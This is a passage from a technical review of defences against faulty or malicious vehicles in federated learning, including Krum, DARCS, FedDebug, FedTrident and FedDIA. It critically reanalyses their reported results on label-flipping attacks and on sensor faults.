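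Uddin and colleagues also repeated the main tests with three random seeds and got lower scores. With swapped labels, the median rule scored 0.728 on average, down from 0.836. That drop is more than eight times the standard deviation between seeds, so something other than the seed probably changed too. Multi-Krum still clearly led on swapped labels, with 0.853 against 0.741 for the geometric median. On multiplied updates, the median, geometric median and Multi-Krum all scored about 0.86. Multi-Krum's lead on swapped labels is therefore the firmer result, though it comes from one dataset and ten vehicles. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that studies in this field differ so much in their data and attacks that methods are hard to compare across them.

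### Vehicles that form clusters and score one another

Cars can also compare updates locally before anything reaches the central server. In a system from Koç University in Istanbul, nearby cars form clusters, and one car in each cluster, the cluster head, combines the members' updates and sends the result to the server. HaghighiFard and Coleri (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning in Multi-hop Cluster-Based VANETs*, describe how the clusters form. A car looking for a cluster gives each head in radio range a score and joins the one with the lowest:

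score = α · |difference in speed| + (1 − α) · (1 − cosine similarity of the two models)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score favours heads that will stay in range and have a model similar to the car's. If the car can't connect to a head, it tries to connect through another member. If that fails, it may become a head itself. The cars still without a cluster choose as head the one whose speed is closest to its neighbours' and whose model has changed direction least since the last round.

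The printed formula does not put speed and similarity on a common scale. With α = 0.5, a speed difference of 5 metres per second adds 2.5 to the score, while even two opposite models add only 1. Unless the software rescales the speeds, the clusters would depend mostly on speed.

In *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025) add a defence called DARCS, which the cluster head runs in each round.

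1. It ranks the members by a reliability score and selects the top 75%. Members that it blocked recently must sit out five rounds.
2. It computes the length of each selected member's update and a Z-score, Z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation. If Z is 3 or more in either direction, it blocks the member.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining update and the cluster's average update. If this value has changed since the last round by more than the member's own threshold, the head goes back to the member's parameters from that round.
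4. It tests the other members' models on validation data and updates their reliability scores.
5. It averages the updates, weighting each by its sender's reliability instead of its amount of data.

A member's reliability score is its average accuracy plus the share of rounds in which the head accepted its update, minus the share in which the head flagged it, with all three weighted equally. The server applies similar checks to the cluster heads. It also compares the clusters' combined updates with one another and blocks any cluster whose update has an average cosine similarity to the others below 0.9.

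The threshold in step 3 starts at 0.90. For a member with an average accuracy of at least 95%, it falls by 0.05 per round until it reaches 0.2. Members with a good record therefore face a stricter test, which is meant to catch a decline early. But a car with an excellent record may suddenly send an update in a new direction when it first drives into snow, and this is the kind of change the test is designed to detect.

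The selection step excludes a quarter of the eligible members even if none has a fault. It can also keep excluding the same ones, because the formulas divide a member's accepted updates and total accuracy by the number of rounds so far. Each round a member sits out therefore seems to lower its score and make it less likely to be selected in the next round. A car that often loses its connection would have the same problem.

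### Outliers that hide in the Z-score

The Z-score test can miss an extreme outlier when there are few vehicles. If five vehicles send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, the outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so its Z-score is only 2.0. It would still be 2.0 if the vehicle had sent nine million. With n vehicles, a single outlier cannot score higher than √(n − 1), so a threshold of 3 cannot catch one in a cluster of fewer than ten cars.

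Several outliers of similar length are even harder to detect, because each lowers the others' Z-scores. If they make up a share s of the vehicles, their Z-score cannot exceed √((1 − s) / s). This limit is 3 for a share of 10% and 2 for the 20% of attackers in HaghighiFard and Coleri's tests. One attack in those tests adds random noise of the same strength to every attacker's update, which makes the updates similar in length. The Z-score must therefore have missed many of these attackers, which may be why it was the weakest defence in the comparison.

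The direction test, as printed, also has a gap because it checks whether the similarity has changed, not whether it is low. A vehicle that has sent updates in the wrong direction since the first round shows no change and passes, and the simulated attackers started in the first round. The text elsewhere describes low similarity itself as the warning sign, so the software may work differently from the printed algorithm. If the software does follow the printed algorithm, the attackers were probably detected mainly through the validation accuracy in the reliability score.

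### What the 17% means

HaghighiFard and Coleri tested DARCS with 25 or 50 simulated vehicles in a one-square-kilometre area. The simulation included the vehicles' movements and radio links, but the model learned to recognize MNIST digits rather than to drive. A fifth of the vehicles added noise to their updates, reversed their gradients so that training increased the error, or did both.

The abstract reports that DARCS converges up to 17% faster. A model counts as converged when its performance has improved by less than a set amount for three rounds in a row. With 25 vehicles and the noise attack, this took 63 rounds with DARCS, 69 with the Z-score and cosine similarity combined, 72 with cosine similarity alone and 76 with the Z-score alone. Without attackers, it took 61. The 17% figure compares DARCS with the Z-score alone, the slowest defence. DARCS took 8.7% fewer rounds than the combined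 defence.

These figures match the results for noise alone, although the abstract attributes them to the combined attack. Under the combined attack, DARCS converged in 65 rounds, 7% fewer than the 70 the combined defence needed, while the Z-score alone never converged.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. The system without attackers appears in all three attack tests with the same settings, yet it took 61, 53 and 62 rounds. That nine-round range is large compared with the 13-round difference that gives the 17% figure.

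Faster convergence also doesn't mean a better model, because a model can stop improving at a low accuracy. The accuracy results are more useful. DARCS stayed within about 3 percentage points of the 95% accuracy reached without attackers, while the simpler defences often lost 8 to 17 points. HaghighiFard and Coleri did not test an undefended system under attack, so the results don't show how much DARCS improves on plain averaging. They also don't report how many healthy vehicles the checks blocked.

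### From attacks to accidents

Both vehicle studies test deliberate attacks, of which label swapping most closely resembles an accidental fault. A software release could mix up two class codes, and the car would then train normally on wrong labels, as the bad vehicles did in the CAN bus tests. Multi-Krum's advantage in those tests should carry over to such a fault, at least if the healthy vehicles' data are no more varied than in the experiment.

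Multiplied updates are less likely to happen by accident, although a wrongly set learning rate could produce them. Limiting the length of each update would prevent most of the damage from them. The noise attack adds about 2 to every parameter, which resembles the effect of corrupted memory or a transmission error more than that of a dirty camera. A sign error in the software could reverse a gradient, but a sensor fault is unlikely to.

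Many sensor faults are subtler than any of these attacks. If one in ten of a car's labels is wrong, most of its update still comes from correct examples, so the update's length and direction may be nearly normal. None of the rules would reliably detect such an update, though the harm from one such car is also small.

An accidental fault can have an effect similar to that of a deliberate backdoor. If a car's detector misses cyclists only at night, the car trains normally on everything else, and the shared model may keep a good overall score while getting worse at detecting cyclists at night. The CAN bus results are a reason to test such situations separately. They don't show that Multi-Krum would catch such a fault, because the attackers there all used the same artificial pattern.

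The number of faulty vehicles matters as much as the type of fault. Both studies focus on large shares of faulty vehicles, up to 40% in one and 20% in the other. If faults are independent, the share in a real fleet will probably be far smaller. In the CAN bus tests, FedAvg's F1 was less than 0.01 below that of the robust rules even when one vehicle in ten had swapped labels. At a fault rate of 1%, a robust rule might do more harm by suppressing updates from cars with unusual but valid data than good by suppressing faulty ones.

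### When many vehicles share a fault

All the rules in this section use similarity between updates as a sign that the updates are sound, but cars with the same bad sensors or software defect also send similar updates.

If most of the vehicles are faulty, the robust rules can be worse than averaging. Suppose two healthy vehicles send updates of 1.0 and 1.1, and three faulty ones each send 9.0. FedAvg gives 5.8 and the trimmed mean gives 6.4. The median, the geometric median and Krum all give 9.0, and the healthy vehicles have no influence on the result.

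As with AutoFed's selection, a minority of faulty vehicles can mislead Krum if the healthy vehicles differ from one another. Suppose ten vehicles train a model with many parameters. Seven are healthy but drive on different roads, so their updates are all 2.0 away from one another. Three have lidars from the same bad batch and send identical updates, each 2.4 away from every healthy one. The server correctly expects at most three bad vehicles, so Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its five nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. A healthy update scores 5 · 2.0² = 20. A faulty one has two neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 3 · 2.4² = 17.3 and is selected.

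| Rule | Distance of the result from the healthy average |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.60 |
| Geometric median | 0.62 |
| Multi-Krum, seven updates kept | 0.90 |
| Krum | 2.01 |

Multi-Krum keeps all three faulty updates but only four of the seven healthy ones, which raises the faulty share from 30% to 43%. The geometric median is no better than averaging. These results don't violate the methods' guarantees, which allow a larger error when healthy updates are far apart.

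A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem. According to Yin and colleagues, if a share α of N machines is bad and each machine has q examples, no method can reduce the error below the order of

α / √q + 1 / √(N · q)

Adding machines reduces only the second term. If 5% of a carmaker's vehicles have the same bad camera, doubling the fleet leaves the first term unchanged, while doubling the data on each vehicle reduces it by about 30%. The result applies to the worst case, in which the bad machines coordinate. A shared fault is closer to that case than independent faults are.

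DARCS compares clusters with one another to catch several compromised cluster heads working together. This could also catch a shared fault concentrated in one cluster, for instance if a delivery company's new vans all drive in the same area. But cars from a bad sensor batch are more likely to be spread across the country. If 30% of the cars in every cluster have the fault, all the clusters' updates shift in the same direction and still agree with one another, so they pass the check. The check might also block a cluster of healthy cars in a snowstorm because its update falls below the required similarity of 0.9.

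The threshold can also exclude clusters without unusual data. If two of three clusters send identical updates and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both, each of the first two has an average similarity of only 0.75. Under the rule as printed, the server would block all three.

A carmaker has information that these rules don't use, such as which sensor batch and software version each car has. The server could average the updates from each sensor batch separately, using cars driven in the same region and weather, and compare the averages. If they still differ by batch, a shared fault is a likely cause, even if most of the fleet has it. The carmaker could also install each new software release on a small share of cars first, so that cars with the old version remain available for comparison. For these comparisons, the server would need to see the individual updates, or at least a separate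 sum for each group.

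## Looking inside the models to find the faulty vehicle

Distance-based rules treat a model as a list of numbers and give every parameter equal weight. If the server can see each vehicle's model, it can also run the models on test inputs and compare how they respond, or examine the few parameters that distinguish between two particular classes.

### FedDebug: comparing active neurons

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) uses differential testing, a software engineering technique that runs several versions of a program on the same input and looks for one that behaves differently. Here the versions are the clients' models. These all have the same architecture, so the server can compare them neuron by neuron. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes one number from its inputs. The server doesn't need the clients' data or labelled test images.

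1. The server generates a pool of 1,000 random images of the right size.
2. It runs every client's model on an image. It keeps the image if enough models (normally at least five) predict the same class and no earlier image produced agreement among exactly the same clients. By default, it stops at ten images.
3. For each image, it records which neurons in each model are active, meaning that their output exceeds 0.003.
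4. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. The client whose omission gives the highest count is the suspect.

Suppose vehicles A to D all activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, plus a few others that vary from car to car, while vehicle E activates only 1, 6 and 7. If the server leaves out E, the remaining vehicles have three active neurons in common. If it leaves out any other vehicle, the group still includes E and has only neuron 1 in common, so E is the suspect.

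Leaving out a vehicle raises the count by the number of neurons that only this vehicle fails to activate. Two vehicles with the same defect can therefore both go undetected. If E and a sixth vehicle both leave neurons 2 and 3 inactive, omitting just one of them does not add these neurons to the count, because the other still fails to activate them. Neurons that only the faulty vehicle activates are never counted.

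Gill and colleagues created faulty clients by changing labels, for example from "bird" to "cat". In the main tests they changed all of a faulty client's labels, because milder faults did little harm. When one client in ten had 70% wrong labels, the shared model's accuracy fell by only about 5%. FedDebug found a single faulty client on all 3,600 test inputs, in tests with 10, 30 or 50 clients, two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST) and three types of network. When only 40% of the client's labels were wrong, FedDebug found it about 88% of the time with ResNet and 58% with DenseNet.

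### Several faulty clients

FedDebug finds several faulty clients by identifying one, removing it and repeating the search. Its average accuracy was 90.3%, but this figure combines nearly perfect results with poor ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on CIFAR-10 and then on FEMNIST.

| Faulty clients | ResNet-50, 30 clients | ResNet-50, 50 clients | DenseNet-121, 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
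| 2 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 100 / 100 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 100 / 100 |
| 5 | 100 / 98 | 54 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
| 7 | 100 / 97.1 | 57.1 / 62.9 | 100 / 95.7 |

The paper defines accuracy as the share of test inputs on which FedDebug finds the correct set of clients. With ten inputs, that share would be a multiple of 10%, so the table probably shows the share of individual faulty clients found. If so, 57.1% means FedDebug found four of the seven faulty clients on average. If it removed seven clients, the other three were healthy.

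The procedure always produces a suspect, even when no vehicle is faulty, and the paper gives no rule for when to stop searching. Gill and colleagues expect a developer to start the search after noticing a problem, such as several clients reporting a high training loss. Such a problem is a reason to look for one faulty vehicle, but it doesn't show whether to remove more vehicles after the first.

Faulty clients are harder to find in larger groups. With two faulty clients and DenseNet, accuracy fell to 75% at 400 clients. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data per client. Another possible reason is that every healthy model also has some inactive neurons, so the more models there are, the fewer neurons are active in all but one.

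The search took an average of 2.1% of a round's training time, with about 5% for 10 clients and 0.5% for 30 or 50. Training time grew almost in proportion to the number of clients, which suggests that the test computer trained them one after another. Vehicles in a real fleet train simultaneously, so the search could take a larger share of training time there, but it took less than three seconds in each test.

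### Replaying a round without one client

FedDebug also lets a developer go back and remove the faulty client. In every round, the server saves the clients' models and the figures they report, such as their losses. The developer can then set a breakpoint. An ordinary debugger pauses the program at a breakpoint, but FedDebug opens a simulation built from the saved data while the live training continues.

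In the simulation, the developer can step from round to round, or step through a single round client by client to see how adding each client's model to the average changes the shared model. If client 5 turns out to be faulty in round 21, for example, the server averages that round's models again without client 5's and restarts training from the corrected result. By default, client 5 cannot take part again.

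Saving the data made aggregation about 48% slower, for instance 3.9 seconds instead of 2.5 with 30 clients, but this was only 1.2% of a round's training time. Storage could be a bigger burden for a carmaker. If each model were 62 megabytes, like AutoFed's, 1,000 vehicles would add 62 gigabytes per round.

The saved models are enough to correct round 21, but not the rounds after it, because every vehicle started those from a model that included client 5's update. The vehicles have to repeat those rounds and may no longer have the data. The experiments measured how well FedDebug finds faulty clients, but not how well the shared model performs after such a repair.

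### Random images or real ones

Random images can expose a model trained on entirely wrong labels. But a detector that misses cyclists only at night might respond to random images as a normal detector would.

*FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the server 100 real, labelled images of handwritten digits. The server runs each client's model on them and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. It subtracts the geometric median of all the clients' activations, then passes the result through an autoencoder that also receives the correct labels. The server rejects every model whose reconstruction error is above the round's average. With 10% or 30% attackers among 1,000 clients, the shared model's accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, even when the attackers taught their models to read an 8 with a white square as a 3. But an above-average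 error is no evidence of a fault, because even in a healthy fleet some models almost always lie above the average, about half of them if the errors are symmetrically distributed. Rejecting healthy models did little harm in the tests because all clients had similar data. Bellafqira and colleagues left heterogeneous data to future work.

### Road surfaces and the output layer

Sheng Liu and Panagiotis Papadimitratos of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm study cars that classify the road surface from camera images to adapt their speed or traction control. Some of the cars deliberately train on wrong labels that mark a dangerous surface as safe. They have developed three defences against this, each building on the last: FLARE, from *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025), then *DEFEND* (2025) and *FedTrident* (2026).

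All three inspect the model's output layer, which has one neuron for each class. From an image's features h, the network computes a probability p for each class. With the standard loss, one training step changes the weights of the neuron for class c by

change = η · (y_c − p_c) · h

where η is the learning rate and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose an image shows water on the road, and the model gives "water" a probability of 0.6, "dry" 0.1 and all other classes together 0.3. The table shows the factor (y_c − p_c) for the correct label and for the wrong one.

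| Output neuron | Labelled "water" | Labelled "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Water | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Dry | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| All others together | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The wrong label reverses and enlarges the change at two output neurons, while the other output neurons change as usual. In ResNet-18, one of the tested networks, these two neurons have only about 1,000 of the model's 11 million parameters, so comparing whole models by distance can easily miss this difference.

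In each round, FedTrident works as follows.

1. For every vehicle k and output neuron l, the server computes Δ(k,l), the change in the neuron's weights.
2. It gives each neuron the score S(l) = (1 + I(l)) · Σₖ ‖Δ(k,l)‖. I(l) is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vehicles' changes and their mean, so it is large when the vehicles disagree about the direction.
3. It takes the two neurons with the highest scores as the true class and the false one.
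4. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, a clustering method based on probabilities, to divide the vehicles into two groups according to their changes at these two neurons.
5. It discards the denser group and averages the other models with equal weights.
6. It can also test the new model on labelled images and return to the previous one if the attacked class has become much harder to recognize.

The printed condition for step 6 is probably missing a minus sign, because as written it would reject any model whose recall on the attacked class had not risen by at least 10 percentage points.

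AutoFed and Krum keep models that lie close together, but step 5 of FedTrident discards them, on the theory that attackers with the same goal produce more similar models than honest drivers on different roads. This suits a fault that many cars share, such as a software release that swaps two classes. If only one vehicle is faulty, or several have different defects, the healthy vehicles' models could form the denser group, and the server would discard them. FLARE instead treats outliers as the bad models.

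### From a suspicious model to an excluded vehicle

The KTH defences also keep a record of each vehicle. FLARE counts how often the server has flagged a vehicle's model and excludes the vehicle once the count passes a threshold. The count never falls, so in a long enough training run even rare false alarms would exclude a healthy vehicle.

DEFEND and FedTrident give each vehicle a rating that can recover. In FedTrident, the rating ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.80. Each accepted model raises it by 0.05. A flagged model lowers it by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30, a third by 0.45, and so on. If a vehicle's first three models are all flagged, the penalties add up to 0.90, so its rating falls to zero and the server excludes it.

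A vehicle's rating can recover from an occasional mistake but not from a moderate rate of false alarms. If the server flags a healthy vehicle at random in a share q of its rounds, the vehicle's rating loses 0.15 · q / (1 − q) per round on average and gains 0.05 · (1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 21%. Above that, the rating tends to fall until the server excludes the vehicle.

Such a rate is plausible because step 4 always produces two groups. Even after the server has excluded all the attackers, it discards one group of healthy vehicles in every round and lowers their ratings. Liu and Papadimitratos recognized part of this problem in FLARE. Because some rounds may have no attackers, they chose a clustering algorithm that does not require a fixed number of groups. FedTrident gives up that safeguard for clustering that they expect to handle ambiguous cases better.

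Exclusion is also harsh for a vehicle that is faulty but not malicious. The server no longer selects an excluded car, so the car can't recover its rating even after someone cleans its camera. In FLARE, the server also reports the exclusion to the authority that issues the car's digital certificates, which can revoke them. These measures make sense for an attacker, but a car with a defect should be sent for service and then allowed to rejoin training.

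### Results on three road-surface tasks

Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident on photographs from the Road Surface Classification Dataset, which has a million images from vehicle cameras. They simulated 100 vehicles, of which 30 were attackers, and selected 20 at random for each of 60 rounds. The attackers labelled water as dry, gravel as asphalt, or very uneven roads as smooth. The table shows averages in per cent over these three tasks and six types of network. The rows for DEFEND and FedAvg under attack were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

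| Method | Attacked class recognized | Attacked class mistaken for the false class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 76.3 | 5.2 | 80.3 |
| FedAvg | 33.4 | 40.9 | 70.7 |
| DEFEND | 71.6 | 8.1 | 76.8 |
| FedTrident | 81.1 | 3.4 | 79.1 |

With plain averaging (FedAvg), the model recognized the attacked class less than half as often as without an attack, while overall accuracy fell by only about 10 points. The other methods compared included Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Even with the best of these for each task and network, the model's recognition rate for the attacked class was on average 18 points lower than with FedAvg and no attack. This comparison is the strongest evidence here that inspecting selected neurons can work better than comparing whole models.

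In the DEFEND paper, Liu and Papadimitratos reported the same performance under attack as without one, and described the gap that FLARE left as "huge". In the larger FedTrident tests, however, DEFEND fell almost 5 points short on the attacked class.

Clustering alone did not catch all the attackers. Adding the ratings improved recognition of the attacked class by 11 points on average. Part of this gain may come from healthy vehicles taking the excluded attackers' places, but a gain this large would be surprising if clustering had already removed every bad model.

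Subtracting the excluded vehicles' past updates from the shared model added another 5 points, but it may overcorrect. The attackers' updates had pushed the model away from "water" and towards "dry", so subtracting them pushes it back towards "water". In the friction task with ResNet-18, the model recognized 88% of the water images after this step, compared with 72% without an attack. Averaged over all tests, FedTrident recognized the attacked class more often than the model without an attack, but its overall accuracy was about a point lower, so it must have done worse on other classes.

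Whether that matters depends on which classes the model confuses. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore also use a safety score that orders the surfaces by danger (dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow, ice) and weights a mistake by (e/2)^d, where d is the number of steps between the true and predicted class. Mistaking ice for a dry road counts 4.6 times as much as a correct answer, and mistaking it for melted snow 1.4 times. But the weight is the same in both directions, so braking for ice on a dry road counts as much as speeding on ice. FedTrident scored 71.3% under attack, close to the 72.5% without an attack.

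FedTrident also worked against attackers who first labelled water as wet and later as dry, and on a combined task of 27 classes. *Resilient federated learning (FL) based autonomous driving and FL Initialisation for security* (2026), a project entry from the Swedish supercomputer centre NSC, describes follow-on work scheduled from April to November 2026.

### What an engineer can learn from it

A large distance between two updates shows only that the models differ, while FedTrident's two neurons also show where they differ. If the neurons stand for "water" and "dry", an engineer can check how the flagged cars label wet roads and whether those cars have the same camera or software version. The neurons don't show the cause, since an attacker and a broken labelling program can affect them in the same way.

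The method should in principle extend to object detectors that have an output for "background". In these detectors, a missing pedestrian label has the same effect as changing the label from "pedestrian" to "background", so it should show up at the output neurons for those two classes. The effects of randomly scrambling all labels, as in the FedDebug tests, would spread across the whole output layer. A model that predicts a steering angle has no classes to compare, but a server could still compare its active neurons.

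FedDebug, FedCAM and the KTH defences do not identify faulty sensors, but the architecture of some driving models might make this possible. AutoFed, for example, processes lidar and radar in separate layers before combining them, so a server could check whether a vehicle's unusual changes are concentrated in one branch. It could also blank out one sensor's input and see whether the vehicle's model then responds like the other vehicles' models. But a fault in one sensor also changes the shared layers, and a badly calibrated lidar might leave no clear trace in its own branch.

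### When healthy vehicles differ strongly

An update from a car that has never driven through water can resemble one from a car that labels water as dry. Every image the first car trains on has some other label, so every training step lowers the "water" neuron's output. If the model gives "water" a probability of 0.05 on a dry road, the factor is −0.05 per image. Twelve such images can change the neuron about as much as one mislabelled water image with a factor of −0.6. The direction of the change can still distinguish the two cars, because dry and flooded roads produce different features, but the directions differ less if the features are similar.

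Step 3 makes this worse because it selects the classes on which the vehicles' models differ most. In a fleet spread from Arizona to Alaska, these may simply be snow and ice. The server would then divide the cars by climate and discard one group.

The KTH tests do vary the mix of classes, and FedTrident's results hardly changed between evenly distributed data and the most uneven setting, a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. That setting is mild compared with a real fleet, although Liu and Papadimitratos call it strongly heterogeneous. With six classes, only about 5% of vehicles have less than 1% of their images in a given class, so nearly every simulated car has images of ice, while many real cars never encounter it.

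The evidence for FedDebug is even weaker. Its heterogeneous clients had different amounts of data but the same random mix of classes, so its perfect score in finding a single faulty client is little guide to how well it would work for cars on different roads.

Liu and Papadimitratos also ran FedTrident on fleets without attackers, but their graphs show only how often the model misclassifies the attacked class as the false one. That rate doesn't measure how many healthy vehicles FedTrident excludes, and it could stay low even if the server had excluded half the fleet.

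## Telling a faulty vehicle from one with rare but valid data

Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are faulty, and a filter catches 95% of the faulty vehicles but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. It excludes 19 faulty vehicles and 49 healthy ones, so 72% of its exclusions are mistakes. To lower that share to 50%, the filter could flag at most 1.9% of the healthy vehicles, and to lower it to 10%, only about one in 460.

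The harm from the 49 mistakes depends on which cars are excluded. Suppose exactly 49 of the healthy cars drive in snow. If the filter's mistakes are random, it excludes about two or three of these cars, and the shared model learns about snow from the rest. But filters flag unusual updates, so the 49 wrongly excluded cars may be exactly the ones in snow. In that case, the overall false exclusion rate is still 5%, but the rate for cars in snow is 100%, and the shared model learns nothing about snow.

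A second check reduces wrongful exclusions only if the first check's mistakes are random. When they are, a server that excludes only vehicles failing two independent checks still catches 18 of the 20 faulty vehicles and wrongly excludes two or three healthy ones. The cars in snow fail both checks for the same reason, so all 49 stay excluded.

*ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust averaging rules, warns that faulty clients can be hard to tell from honest clients with rare data. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that attackers can hide in the differences between honest clients, and scores clients on dissimilarity as well as closeness. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on poorly connected devices, does not address the problem because it assumes that every participant is honest.

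### The argument that robustness and learning conflict

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that better filters cannot solve this problem, because anyone who knows enough to recognize bad updates reliably has little left to learn from the other participants. They call what a participant can still gain from the others' data its learning potential. For a server, this is how much it needs the vehicles' data.

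Filters can be divided into two types. A distance-based filter, such as Multi-Krum, accepts an update if it lies within a distance δ of some reference. A behaviour-based filter runs the model on labelled data and compares its errors with those of a reference model.

The argument about distance has three steps.

1. A perfect filter needs a reference and a threshold that admit every good update and no bad one.
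2. Anyone who has these can search for an update within the threshold, and whatever the search finds will be good.
3. That participant can therefore build a good model without the others.

An attacker can exploit an imperfect filter by staying just below its threshold δ in every round, which moves the model by up to τ · δ in τ rounds. A smaller δ slows the attacker but also slows learning from honest participants. Raynal and Troncoso showed this on handwritten digits with a rule by which each participant shortens any update more than δ from its own. With δ = 0.5, honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds, even without an attack. With δ = 5 they learned quickly, but 2 attackers among 20 participants took almost complete control of the model.

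A server can test a vehicle's model only on data the server has, but the model may be useful because it was trained on data the server lacks. If the server has no images of snow, these tests can't distinguish an unusual model that has learned to drive in snow from one trained on images from a dirty lens.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this with ten honest participants, one of which judged the others' updates using its own data. The researchers counted an update as harmful if it did worse than the reference on the whole dataset. When the judge had a random 10% of the training data, two behaviour-based filters accepted 32% and 37% of the harmful updates. When its data covered only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. A server with its own test data had similar results.

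The experiment included no clients with defective data, so these figures don't mean that a third of broken cameras would go unnoticed. Here, even an honest update counts as harmful if it scores slightly worse than the reference, and such borderline cases are the hardest to judge.

The driving experiment is less convincing. Eleven vehicles learned to predict a steering angle from road images, and one of them attacked by sending the negative sum of all the other updates, which makes the plain average zero. The error settled at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study of this system. Part of that gap may come from shorter training, since this experiment ran for 300 rounds and the original for 3,000. With either Multi-Krum or a rule that limits the length of updates, the final model predicted 0° for every image. Multi-Krum's failure is surprising because it should easily reject the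 attacker's update. If ten healthy vehicles each send about 1.0, the attacker sends about −10.

### Where the argument leaves room

The theorem about distance applies only to perfect filters, but a fleet can benefit from an imperfect one. The proof about behaviour relies on a test set that is representative for every possible model, whereas a server has to judge only the models it receives, which takes much less data. Suppose the server has images of 100 labelled pedestrians in snow, of whom a healthy detector would find 80% and a faulty one 50%. The measured shares would typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, so the server could tell the two detectors apart, even though 100 pedestrians are too few to train a good detector. The argument still holds for conditions that the server has no examples of.

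Raynal and Troncoso's argument is also about attacks rather than faults. They explicitly leave out defences against non-adversarial failures and methods in which participants clean their own data, so the argument doesn't cover a car that tests its own sensors or a carmaker that looks up which cars have the same camera.

The conflict is weaker when healthy vehicles agree more closely, because robust rules can then guarantee smaller errors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which healthy vehicles are in the majority and all send the same update, and the rule recovers the average of their updates exactly.

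Nearest-neighbour mixing can preserve more of the differences between healthy vehicles when few are faulty. If the server expects f of n vehicles to be faulty, it replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) states that this improves robustness if the share of bad clients is below κ / (8 + 9κ), where κ measures the rule's worst-case error. For κ = 1, the limit is about 6%.

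In the fleet of 1,000, suppose the 931 healthy cars on clear roads send 1.0, the 49 healthy cars in snow send 3.0 and the 20 faulty cars send 9.0. The healthy average is 1.10. FedAvg gives 1.26 because it includes the faulty updates, while the median gives 1.0, which reflects neither the faults nor the snow. Mixing with f = 20 replaces each car's update with the average of the 980 updates closest to it. For a car on a clear road, those are the updates from the 980 healthy cars, so its mixed update is 1.10. Most of the fleet is on clear roads, so the median of the mixed updates is also 1.10.

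This depends on a good estimate of f. If the operator cautiously sets f to 100, the 900 closest updates all come from clear roads, and the result is 1.0 again. The faulty updates must also be farther from the majority than the snow updates are. If the faulty cars sent 2.0, the closest 980 updates would include all 20 faulty ones and only 29 of the 49 from snow.

*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) compares activation patterns inside the models. Its measure is meant to distinguish clients that are different but stable from those whose updates diverge strongly from the shared model. This could keep a car that always drives in the mountains from being excluded, but a car whose lidar is always one degree off might look just as stable.

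### FedDIA: weighting by difficulty and improvement

A server can judge an update by whether training helped, rather than by how unusual the update is. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) presents FedDIA, a method for robots that learn to navigate by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for a reward. A robot in an empty hall soon has little left to learn, but FedAvg still gives its updates as much weight as those from a robot in a cluttered room. Weighting by reward would give the robot in the empty hall even more influence, since rewards are highest where the task is easiest.

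In each round, robot i measures its average total reward, or return, with the shared model before training and with its own model afterwards. The server then computes

Δᵢ = return after − return before

Iᵢ = norm(max(0, Δᵢ))

Dᵢ = 1 − norm(return before)

scoreᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 + α · Dᵢ)

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / τ)

Here "norm" rescales the values across all robots so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. I is improvement, D is difficulty and w is the robot's weight in the average. Tun and colleagues set both α and τ to 1. If no robot improves, all get equal weight.

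In the following example with invented returns, the defective robot and the robot among dense obstacles start with the same low return, so we can't tell them apart by difficulty alone.

| Robot | Return before | Return after | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arena | 190 | 192 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Some obstacles | 120 | 140 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Dense obstacles | 40 | 80 | 2.00 | 64% |
| Defective | 40 | 20 | 0.00 | 9% |

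FedDIA gives the defective robot about as much weight as a healthy one with nothing left to learn. It never excludes a robot, because with these settings the highest possible weight is only about 7.4 times the lowest.

Tun and colleagues simulated eight robots, each in a walled arena five metres square. Four arenas had no obstacles, two had 20 randomly placed pillars, and two had 25 pillars in a fixed grid. To simulate a defect such as a failed wheel motor, they replaced the actions of one robot in a grid arena with random ones during training. The table shows how often, in per cent, the shared model reached its goal without a collision, averaged over five environments and three runs. FedKL limits how far a robot's outputs move from those of the shared model, and FGRL weights each robot by how much it has improved since its previous round.

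| Method | All robots healthy | One defective |
|---|---|---|
| FedDIA | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Reward-weighted | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| FedProx | 67.6 | 64.7 |
| FedKL | 66.9 | 60.8 |
| FedAvg | 68.7 | 55.0 |
| FGRL | 56.3 | 36.9 |

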